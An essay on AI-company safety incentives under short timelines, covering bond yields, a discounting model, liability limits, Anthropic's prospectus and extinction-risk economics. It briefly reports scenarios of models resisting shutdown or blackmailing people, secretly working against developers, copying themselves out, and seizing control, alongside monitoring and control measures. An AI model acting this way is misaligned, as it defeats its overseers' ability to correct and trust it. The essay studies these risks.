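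Chow and colleagues considered inequality in their 2023 post and thought it a smaller problem. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, so their wish to spend sooner should dominate, and that the whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without broad benefits. Maresca's case of 11% growth is less extreme, and if he is right, investors could expect transformative AI soon without any rise in yields. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because that would leave nobody better off.

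Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People may value an extra dollar less if growth brings only more of what they already have, but still want it if growth brings new things to buy. Andrews and Farboodi mention models of this kind, in which faster growth need not raise real yields.

Another possibility is that good news about AI makes government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the U.S. government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this in the price of insurance against a U.S. default, which shows no strong pattern around the releases.

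The test is also poor at detecting fear of disasters that people would survive. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect such disasters to lower real rates, because people save more when they fear hard times. A costly attack by AI agents, like the one Amodei warned about, would be one such disaster. Low yields are therefore weak evidence that investors don't fear that kind of harm, even if they are better evidence that fear of extinction isn't widespread.

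### Betting on an early arrival

If bond prices are wrong, an investor who knows better should be able to profit by correcting them. An investor with a short timeline could borrow at today's long-term rates, or sell borrowed bonds and buy them back more cheaply once yields rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was available in the American government bond market alone. But a bet on transformative AI is harder to profit from than most bets.

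*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) argues that betting on short timelines ties up an investor's money until the money is no use. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Jakob imagines a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Its last owner gets nothing of value, because by then the owner is dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. Nobody should therefore pay for the machine the day before the payout, so nobody should pay for it the day before that, and so on back to the present.

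Investors with short timelines could still affect rates by spending their savings instead of betting. But Jakob estimates that the world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion and that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. A small group of well-informed investors could therefore be right about AI without affecting bond yields.

Joel Becker replied that an investor can profit before transformative AI arrives if other people come to share the investor's view, and that the investor can tell them about it after placing the bet. Chow and colleagues' advice to bet on rising rates would have paid off, because the 30-year real yield has roughly doubled since they gave it. The usual explanations for that rise have little to do with AI, so the bet would have made money whether or not their reasoning about AI was sound.

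Maresca, who also commented on Jakob's post, thought that money would keep some value even if everyone became extremely rich, because people would still want to be richer than their neighbours. Traders who expected yields to rise shortly before transformative AI would then bet a little before the rise, others would bet earlier still, and yields would rise sooner. Jakob answered that this also weakens the original argument, because savers have less reason to stop saving if money is still worth having after transformative AI.

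The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed that short timelines are a poor basis for investing. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were buying AI shares because the returns were better than from betting on interest rates. They were planning for futures in which property rights survive. But in April 2023, after reading investors' statements and talking to investors, he concluded that most did not have short timelines, and that those who did were too few to set prices even in the semiconductor industry. The number with short timelines may well have grown since.

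### What a share price can show

Low bond yields are evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, and high AI share prices don't necessarily outweigh it. Investors who expect transformative AI may buy AI shares, but a company can be very profitable without transforming the economy. An investor might pay a high price for Anthropic because she expects it to sell a lot of software, without having a view on when AI will match human abilities or what might go wrong.

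Suppose shares in an AI company will be worth $200 if all goes well and nothing after a disaster. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, an investor who puts the chance of disaster at 25% will pay up to $150. An investor who sees no danger but expects weaker results to leave the shares worth $150 will also pay up to $150. If the shares trade at $150, the price doesn't show which of them is buying.

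Even good news about AI has an unclear effect on share prices. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could raise both a company's profits and interest rates, and higher rates would make future profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI companies, or in the wider American stock market.

Companies' spending may be more informative, because it commits them to a view of the future. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the technology companies' spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expectations for growth but a great deal of uncertainty. This is some evidence that the people doing the spending expect AI to have large economic effects, but not that they expect a catastrophe.

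### Four kinds of investor

An investor's attitude to safety depends partly on whether they expect transformative AI to arrive within their investment horizon and whether they think it is likely to do serious harm when it does.

| | Expects serious danger | Expects little danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects transformative AI soon** | Could suffer the harm while still invested, so has a reason to pay for prevention | Wants the company to get there quickly and share in the profits |
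| **Expects it later or never** | Expects to have sold before the worst harm arrives | Judges the company by its ordinary sales and costs |

The challenge to the horizon mismatch argument relies on an incentive that investors have only if they expect advanced AI to arrive soon and to be seriously dangerous. Even then, they may see little point in protecting their money against extinction, since no other investment would survive it. The horizon mismatch argument still applies to investors who don't expect danger until 2050. Investors who expect little danger won't pay much to prevent it, however long they plan to hold their shares.

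Nobody seems to have counted how many investors fall into each group. Bond yields suggest that people who expect extinction within a few years don't control much of the world's savings, but bondholders are not the owners of AI companies. Some buyers of AI shares, including acquaintances of Shulman's, do have short timelines. These acquaintances were planning for futures in which they could keep their gains, so many of them may belong, at least as investors, in the group that expects little danger.

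Competition for the shares makes this more likely. If two investors agree that a company will be worth $200 a share if all goes well, the one who sees no danger will pay more than the one who fears a disaster. Unless the worried investor wants a stake for some other reason, such as a say in how the company is run, the shares will tend to go to investors who worry less.

A change in timelines can therefore push shareholders in opposite directions. If Hassabis persuades shareholders to expect advanced AI in 2029 instead of 2045, those who fear it gain a reason to want more spending on safety, while those who don't fear it gain a reason to want the company to go faster.

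## How much a closer date changes the weight a firm gives to harm

A shareholder or executive who expects advanced AI soon, and thinks it dangerous, has a new reason to pay for safety. The strength of that reason depends on how much closer the expected date has moved, how long they expect to stay with the company, and how heavily they discount later losses. A simple model can combine the three. It uses illustrative round numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI companies. It can therefore show the direction and rough size of the change in incentives, but it cannot predict what any company will spend.

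The model measures the *counted share of harm*, the fraction of expected harm left after a decision-maker discounts it and ignores any beyond the horizon. A share of 100% would mean treating all the harm as if it were happening today.

### How the counted share works

Suppose a harm worth $1 will happen once, at an unknown date, and has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. If the median date is three years away, there is a 50% chance that the harm happens within three years. The chance is about 21% in the first year and 21% of the remaining 79%, or about 16%, in the second.

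The firm multiplies each year's chance by what a dollar lost in that year is worth today. It adds up the results as far as its horizon, H, and stops. With a discount rate of 10% and a horizon of five years, the sum looks like this:

| Year | Chance that the harm comes in that year | Value today of $1 lost in the middle of that year | Contribution to the counted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | $0.95 | 19.6% |
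| 2 | 16.4% | $0.86 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 13.0% | $0.78 | 10.1% |
| 4 | 10.3% | $0.70 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 8.2% | $0.64 | 5.2% |
| Total | 68.5% | | about 56% |

Nearly a third of the probability falls after year five, and the firm gives it no weight. Doing the same sum over very short intervals instead of whole years gives a formula:

counted share = λ/(λ + r) × (1 − e^(−(λ + r)H))

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the harm arrives, which equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median in years, r is the discount rate, and e is the constant of about 2.718. The first part of the formula is the share of the harm that would remain after discounting if the firm had no limit on its horizon. It is close to 1 when λ is much larger than r. The second part removes harm that arrives after the firm's horizon, H.

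A five-year horizon is about as long as the median tenure of a large American company's chief executive, and a year longer than a typical share grant takes to vest. The best evidence on discount rates is Gormsen and Huber's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), which uses about 7,000 figures from transcripts of analyst calls held by 3,000 firms in 20 countries. Most firms put their cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders require, at between 7% and 10%. On average, firms discounted future returns at 3 percentage points more than that cost. Subtracting inflation of 2% or 3% leaves a discount rate of roughly 7% to 11%, so 10% is towards the top of the range for large listed companies. Investors in start-ups usually want more.

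Gormsen and Huber also found that most firms change their discount rate less than once every five years, so it is reasonable to hold r fixed while the expected date changes.

For comparison, a second calculation covers society as a whole. It discounts at 2% and has no horizon, because society never cashes out. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the right rate for judging long-term public projects. The median answer was 2%, and over three-quarters found that figure acceptable.

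### A median of three years instead of thirty

When the median date is 30 years away, the firm counts about 9% of the harm. When it is three years away, the firm counts about 56%, or 6.5 times as much. Society counts 54% of the harm in the first case and 92% in the second. The closer date therefore greatly shrinks the horizon problem but doesn't eliminate it, since society still gives the harm 1.6 times as much weight as the firm does, down from 6.2 times.

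Most of the change comes from the chance that the harm arrives within five years, which rises from 11% to 69%. When the harm is distant, the horizon matters much more than the discount rate. Removing the horizon would raise the firm's share from 9% to 19%, while cutting its discount rate to 2% would raise it only to 10%. When the harm is near, the two matter about equally, since removing the horizon would raise the share from 56% to 70% and cutting the rate would raise it to 66%. A company with a three-year timeline that still spends too little may be discounting too heavily, so lengthening its executives' contracts would solve only part of the problem.

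How much a firm spends depends on the weight it gives the harm and on how much good each extra dollar does. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) assumes that when nobody knows how hard a safety problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, so each doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success. On this assumption, a firm that keeps spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself will spend in proportion to the weight it gives the harm. If the firm would bear the whole loss itself, the closer date would raise its spending 6.5-fold and bring it from about 16% to about 61% of what society would choose.

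### Horizons of one year and ten years

A five-year horizon is too long for some people and too short for others. Anthropic's staff could sell a large part of their shares within months of its listing, so one year may be more accurate for them. Ten years suits a new venture fund.

| | Counts, with a 30-year median | Counts, with a 3-year median | Rise | Society's weight compared with the firm's, before and after |
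|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, H = 1 year | 2% | 20% | 9.0-fold | 25 times, then 4.7 times |
| Firm, H = 5 years | 9% | 56% | 6.5-fold | 6.2 times, then 1.6 times |
| Firm, H = 10 years | 13% | 67% | 5.1-fold | 4.0 times, then 1.4 times |
| Society, no horizon | 54% | 92% | 1.7-fold | |

The weight given to harm rises most, proportionally, for the people with the shortest horizons, but it starts so low that they still ignore four-fifths of the harm. Even a three-year timeline is long for an engineer who plans to sell next spring. By contrast, the horizon now hardly matters for the managers of a new fund. Nearly all the difference between their 67% weight and society's 92% comes from their higher discount rate.

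The result depends much less on the discount rate than on the horizon. At a rate of 15%, a firm with a five-year horizon counts 8% of the harm when the median date is distant and 52% when it is near, which is almost the same rise as before.

### Harm that follows the technology by several years

These figures treat the median as the date of the harm, but the harm may come some time after the technology. Suppose it comes three years after transformative AI. A firm with a five-year horizon then counts the harm only if the technology arrives within two years, which has a 37% chance if the median arrival is three years away. The firm also discounts the harm for three more years, so the share it counts falls from 56% to about 25%.

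Society's share falls only from 92% to 87%, so the ratio of society's share to the firm's rises again, from 1.6 to 3.5. If the lag is five years or more, the firm gives the harm no weight, even if it expects transformative AI tomorrow.

Under one forecast, a harm that required AI to be running much of the economy would come three years after the first breakthrough. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a sequence that begins in 2027 with an AI system able to replace a top researcher at an AI company. In 2028 each company has between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. Robots catch up in 2029, and in 2030 billions of superhuman systems are at work throughout politics, the military and the rest of society. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gave these as median dates and thought things could move even faster.

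Other harms could come sooner. Someone could steal a model as soon as it was worth stealing, and the attack by a swarm of agents that Amodei warned about could come before transformative AI exists. For harms like these, the lag is zero or negative, so 56% may be too low.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers several dangers that could unfold over the following century. A handful of people might come to control most of the world's resources, persuasive AI might make people worse at working out what is true, or a society might fix its values permanently before thinking them through. A company with a three-year timeline could have a strong reason to guard against a cyberattack in 2028 but almost none to guard against these slower dangers.

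### Research that takes years to work

Preventing a harm also takes time. If a safety project starts today but gives no protection for three years, a firm with a five-year horizon counts only the harm that falls between years three and five.

| | 30-year median | 3-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Firm (10%, five-year horizon) | 3% | 13% |
| Society (2%, no horizon) | 47% | 43% |

The firm's share rises by a factor of about 4.4 but remains low. Society's share falls slightly. A closer date makes society give the harm more weight, but it also raises the chance that the harm will arrive before the research is ready, from 7% with a 30-year median to 50%.

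Cotton-Barratt describes this effect as part of a discount rate. A project that pays off later is worth less partly because disaster may happen first. With a three-year median, λ is about 23% a year, so the chance of an earlier disaster reduces the value of slow research more than twice as fast as the firm's own 10% rate.

A closer date therefore increases the weight given to harm that slow research could prevent, but only up to a point. A firm with these settings counts at most about 13% of the harm that research taking three years could prevent. This peak comes when the median is a little under three years, and with a median of one year the firm counts only 6%. Society's share peaks at about 59%, when the median is roughly ten years, and falls to 11% when the median is one year.

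The right lead time for safety research is uncertain. In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to start early, which he called "serial depth". Some research has to go through stages in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. But Ord was less certain of this than of his other points, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He also gave a reason to wait, which he called "nearsightedness". People working long before a danger arrives may choose the wrong problem, and he thought it plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

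When Ord wrote, experts' median date for human-level AI was around 2040. With a median three years away, nearsightedness about future systems is a weaker reason to wait, because researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Running out of time also becomes a greater worry.

A lag before the harm gives researchers more time. If the harm always comes at least three years from now, research that takes three years will be ready for all of it. Society would then count 87% of the harm that such research could prevent, compared with 43% when the harm comes as soon as the technology does. The firm would count 25%, because most of the harm would still fall beyond its horizon. It would therefore have little reason to pay for the research, even though the research would be ready in time.

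### Quick fixes and slow research

A firm that decides to spend more on safety must still choose what to fund, such as the three-year project or a fix that starts working after six months and remains effective.

| Share of the harm counted | Firm, 30-year median | Firm, 3-year median | Society, 30-year median | Society, 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix (works after six months) | 8% | 46% | 52% | 81% |
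| Slow research (works after three years) | 3% | 13% | 47% | 43% |
| How many times better slow research must be to win | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The last row shows how much more harm slow research would have to prevent per dollar than quick research, once it was working, to be the better choice. Society would prefer slow research that was only slightly better if the median date were distant, but would need it to be nearly twice as good if the median were near. The firm's requirement also rises as the date gets closer, and is higher than society's in both cases. A closer date therefore makes the firm spend more on safety but shifts that spending towards quick results. Much of the shift is justified, since society would also favour quicker results, but the firm's standard for slow research is still about twice society's.

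Hobbhahn reaches a similar view of priorities by asking what an AI company could do in two or three years. He assumes no major breakthroughs in understanding how models work inside or in supervising systems more capable than people, and that researchers will have to use better versions of today's tools. He prioritizes several of these, including automatic monitors that watch a model's written reasoning and actions, and "control" techniques, which aim to prevent damage even if a model is secretly working against its developer. He wants fundamental research to continue but considers it too risky to rely on when time is short.

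Some of the cheapest measures on Hobbhahn's list are also among the quickest. A simple probe, a small calculation on a model's internal activity meant to detect bad behaviour, takes so little computing power that a company could run thousands at once. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice. A company with a three-year timeline and a five-year horizon should find them attractive, so if it still neglects them, its horizon is unlikely to be the main reason.

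Security is a harder case. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably can't carry out the strictest published recommendations for protecting their models within two or three years. Some measures that will matter once AI automates AI research may seem unnecessary today but take a few years to develop, so they will exist only if a company starts early. In this they resemble slow research, even though the danger they address is near, and judging by the model, a firm with a five-year horizon would undervalue them.

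In a note written for people trying to make the arrival of AI go well, rather than for companies, Forethought argues against always concentrating on short timelines. It compares how much effect their work could have if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that work to prevent AI systems from seizing control probably achieves most if full automation is two to ten years away. People who can start immediately have most influence towards the shorter end of that range, while money has more effect towards the longer end because it takes time to set up new organisations and train new researchers.

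An AI company could raise its safety budget in an afternoon, but it couldn't hire and train enough specialists to use the money within a month. A sudden shortening of timelines may therefore increase what the company is willing to pay for safety research long before it increases the amount of useful research. Moving existing researchers from other projects would be faster.

Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to work on early dangers. A danger that arrives soon will have had less work done on it, so extra work should achieve more. In 2015 he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare human-level AI arriving within 20 years with its arrival in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates implied that the early date was 0.22 times as likely, that work on the later danger would eventually receive ten times the resources, and that work done in 2015 was 1.5 times as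 well aimed at the early danger. Multiplying the three figures makes extra work on the early danger about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

His second calculation assumes instead that work done today attracts more work in future, and it favours the later danger by about 1.5 to 1. The estimates varied widely, and in some cases replacing one person's with another's would reverse the result. He concluded that neither kind of work was so much better that people should abandon the other.

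AI might also shorten the lead time. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that even a very incomplete research programme can be useful, because future AIs could continue it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. If automation cut the lead time from three years to one, the firm's counted share in the model would rise from 13% to 37%, and society's from 43% to 72%.

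Hobbhahn sets two minimum requirements for the first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research. It must not be successfully deceiving its developers, and it must be impossible to steal and unable to copy itself elsewhere. Companies would have to meet both requirements before trusting the system with the slow work, so the prospect of automated research is a further reason to put monitoring and security first. People would also still have to spend time on a research programme before an AI could take it over.

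### What the model leaves out

Assuming a constant yearly chance of harm makes the model easy to work with, but few people's forecasts look like that. If a forecast changed from certain harm in exactly 30 years to certain harm in exactly three, a firm with a five-year horizon would go from counting none of the harm to counting 74% of it. A constant yearly chance makes this change smaller because it always leaves some probability on an early date and some on a late one.

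Most people are also unsure which timeline is right. Someone who gives equal odds to the 3-year and 30-year medians would count about 33% of the harm, and someone who gives the 3-year median a one-in-four chance would count about 21%. The news that AI may come soon therefore affects them much less than it affects someone certain of the 3-year median, who would count 56%. An investor who doesn't believe the news at all stays at 9%.

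The model assumes the danger is the same size whenever it arrives. Forethought expects the danger of AI systems seizing control to be greater on short timelines, mainly because AI would then probably improve faster once it could automate its own development. Institutions would have less warning, and developers who use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones would find it harder to keep up. If the expected harm were twice as large on a three-year timeline as on a 30-year one, the firm would give it 13 times as much weight instead of 6.5. Forethought also mentions that short timelines could make the danger smaller, because today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align with human values than whatever replaces them.

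The sharp horizon is a simplification. A firm counts a larger share of the harm than the formula gives if its stock price already reflects later harms, or if its founder expects to stay for decades.

Finally, the model includes only losses, although shorter timelines also bring profits closer. It also has the firm bearing the whole loss, when much of it would fall on other people.

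## Who bears the loss when it falls within the horizon

When an AI company spends a billion dollars on safety, its owners pay the whole billion. If the spending prevents a disaster, whether in three years or in thirty, most of the benefit goes to people who have no stake in the company. Roe, the law professor who treats climate change as a commons problem, thinks this mismatch between who pays and who benefits explains most of the damage that people blame on short-termism.

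Roe sorts the usual complaints about big companies into two types. In Type A, companies invest too little, cut research or use up their cash buying back shares. They may have a short horizon, because these choices will leave them worth less in the long run. In Type B, companies pollute, mistreat their staff or take risks that endanger the financial system. They may do very well in the long run, because the harm falls on other people.

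Roe illustrates the difference with oil companies. They are among the most far-sighted businesses in the world, with planning departments that project energy needs and possible oil fields decades ahead. They still sell fuel that warms the planet, because they don't pay for the warming, and planning further ahead would not change that. Roe says much the same of drivers, including himself. Someone can worry about the climate in 2060 and still drive to work, because one car makes almost no difference to the climate its driver will live in.

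The banks of 2008 are a closer match for AI companies, because the danger was a rare disaster. Roe imagines bankers who hold their bank's shares for the long run and follow a strategy that usually earns them $1 million a year but occasionally costs the economy $1 trillion. They would still choose that strategy, because they bear only a small part of the loss. Some studies of real banks link short-term pay to fragility, and others find no effect. Banks that paid executives more in pensions and similar claims, which lose value if the bank fails but don't gain if it booms, did better in the crisis. Roe takes this as support for his view, but a pension is also a long-term claim, so longer horizons could explain some of the difference.

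The founders of an AI company might likewise plan to run it for forty years and still release a model that helps strangers build weapons, if they expected to keep the profits without bearing the losses.

Roe argues that distant lawsuits really are less likely to succeed, in response to critics who think companies discount them too heavily. By the time the harm appears, the company may have shut down, nobody may be able to prove the cause, or the legal deadline for suing may have passed. All three are less likely when the harm comes soon. The victim of an AI accident in 2029 would probably find the developer still in business and the evidence still fresh. Shorter timelines may therefore raise the share of the loss that a company has to pay, as well as the weight it gives to that payment, provided the company has enough money.

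### When a company cannot pay

Under limited liability, a company's victims can recover only what the company itself owns. In a 1986 article on the "judgment-proof problem", the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do will treat any harm beyond their assets as if it cost nothing. They will take too little care, do too much of the risky activity, and have too little reason to buy insurance.

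Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. A safety programme would halve that chance. The programme is worth $500 billion to society (0.5% of $100 trillion) but at most $10 billion to the shareholders (0.5% of $2 trillion). If the programme costs $50 billion, the company will turn it down, even if courts are certain to hold the company liable.

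The *private share of the loss*, the fraction of the total harm that falls on the company's owners or managers, is at most 2% here. The owners therefore give the harm at most a fiftieth of the weight that society does, even before discounting. The horizon gap multiplies this underweighting. In the earlier model, a firm with a five-year horizon underweighted a harm with a 30-year median by a factor of 6.2, and one with a 3-year median by a factor of 1.6.

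| Weight given to a $100 trillion harm | 30-year median | 3-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $54 trillion | $92 trillion |
| Company, if it bore the whole loss | $9 trillion | $56 trillion |
| Company, bearing 2% of the loss | $0.17 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Society's weight compared with the company's 2% | About 310 times | About 80 times |

The closer date removes about three-quarters of the total gap, but the company still gives the harm only about an eightieth of the weight it should. A reform that then made its owners as patient as society would reduce this 80-fold gap to 50-fold. If the company could somehow pay for all the harm instead, the gap would fall to 1.6-fold.

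These results depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The attack by AI agents that Amodei warned about might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a $2 trillion company could afford. If courts made it pay in full, only the horizon gap would remain, and a nearer date would remove most of it. If victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, the total gap would be about 25-fold with the distant date and 6.5-fold with the near one. Short timelines should therefore increase companies' caution most for disasters that are large but not large enough to bankrupt them.

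The 2% is also the most that shareholders can lose, and victims would probably collect less. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, which would disappear along with its customers. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash when it filed for its listing. After a catastrophe, victims might have to compete for that cash with the company's computing suppliers.

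### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that list their shares in the United States must describe anything that could seriously hurt the investment. These risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. They fill 38 of more than 250 pages in the comparable document from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists are normal, as the listings expert Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but few companies warn, as Anthropic does, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also writes that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation.

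The risk factors in a prospectus are about losses to shareholders, so Anthropic mostly describes these dangers by what they would do to its business. For example, its models might improve too fast for its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was playing down the danger. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly treats rogue AI as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits and tighter regulation. These descriptions give a fair idea of what the private share of the loss consists of, though not of how much Anthropic's founders care about strangers, which a prospectus isn't meant to show.

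Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. An accident at Anthropic must likewise put its rivals' business at risk, so when Anthropic prevents one, it protects their profits and gets nothing from them in return. The company also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That would leave dangers that Anthropic's own precautions cannot remove.

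Anthropic says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. That cover would have paid about a fifth of the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic was then funding partly from its own resources.

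Being uninsured can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for its own accidents. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so losses beyond that amount give it no further reason to be careful, and the people harmed would have no insurer to cover the rest.

Anthropic's legal form could make its private share of the harm matter less. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Directors who took this literally could count all $100 trillion of the harm. But Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over how directors balance these interests, so everyone else has to trust the directors.

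### The people in charge would die too

If AI killed everyone, limited liability wouldn't save an AI company's executives, its investors or their families, so it seems that even selfish people at the company should want to prevent it. Some AI company employees feel personally at risk. An Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

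In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates what selfish people should be willing to pay. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably pay 5% to 10% of their income every year to avoid it, as long as the spending is effective.

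To allow for money that works badly, Jones derives a rule for the share of income, *s*, that people should spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of an average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of their income.

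His full model assumes a one-off 1% chance of extinction in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model also assumes that people give no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

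Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, people should spend 8.1% of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the runs they should spend at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year in America). In most of the other runs they should spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little good. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

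Other economists reach similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid even a very low chance of disaster, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal". That figure assumes the sacrifice would eliminate the risk, which nobody knows how to do. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for future generations.

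The date of the danger matters less in Jones's calculation than it does for a shareholder. If the danger is 5 years away instead of 20, yearly spending should rise from 10.2% to 16.9% of GDP, because there are fewer years in which to spend. Total spending falls from about two years' GDP to less than one. A 40-year-old executive who will sell her shares in 2028 can expect to be alive in 2056, so fear for her own life already gave her a reason to care about a distant danger. Short timelines strengthen that reason, but much less than they strengthen the financial one.

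### Why selfish people might still not pay

In Jones's model, an American who gives up 15.8% of average output per person, or about $13,000, knows that everyone else is doing the same. If she paid alone, she would be $13,000 poorer and practically no safer. A selfish person should therefore vote for a tax to fund safety research but not donate to it. Jones says that the companies' actions have "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

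People who run AI companies are in a stronger position, because one of their decisions can direct billions of dollars. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point with a $10 billion programme. An engineer with $2 million in shares would bear a millionth of the cost, or $10,000. At the standard value of a life, $10 million, the extra safety is also worth $10,000 to her, so she should be indifferent. A founder with 1% of the company, or $20 billion in shares, would bear $100 million, and should agree only if she values her life at $100 billion or more, at least five times her holding.

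The engineer might support the programme, since her money is no use to her if she dies, and someone with $20 billion may hardly notice losing $100 million. She may also want to save her children and friends. But the programme would be worth about $3.4 trillion to the American population, or 340 times its cost, while the insiders would roughly break even. If it were slightly more expensive or less effective, it would still be worth far more to the public than it cost, but the engineer would oppose it if she considered only herself.

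The calculation also assumes that the company can reduce the risk by itself. If five companies each had a 1% chance of causing extinction, making one perfectly safe would cut the total risk from about 5% to about 4%. That is a large improvement, but everyone at the safe company would still be exposed to the risk from the other four. If the company became safe by slowing down, customers and researchers might also move to a less careful rival. Jones described a company's reasoning to Gilson: "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." How true this is depends on how rivals respond. If they undid nine-tenths of the benefit, the founder would have to value her life at $1 trillion.

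### Longer lives and greater wealth

People who fear that AI will kill them may also hope that it will make them live longer or become very rich. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which is also a term in the interest-rate formula. If that term is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

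In these models, poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they have less to lose and would benefit more from extra money. The heads of AI companies should therefore be among the most cautious people in the world. But the models include only consumption, and a founder may also want fame, power, or to be the person who built the AI.

Even for the rich, the prospect of a longer life is a stronger reason to accept the risk of extinction than the prospect of more money. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but they value extra years of life for the same reason they want to avoid extinction. Jones finds that if AI could reduce deaths from other causes, people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction.

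The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this furthest. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, it would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, then launching it raises life expectancy when

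(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This compares launching immediately with never launching, and counts only people who are already alive. In Bostrom's other models, people can wait while the technology becomes safer, and the best choice is often a delay of months or a few years. He favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have it to study.

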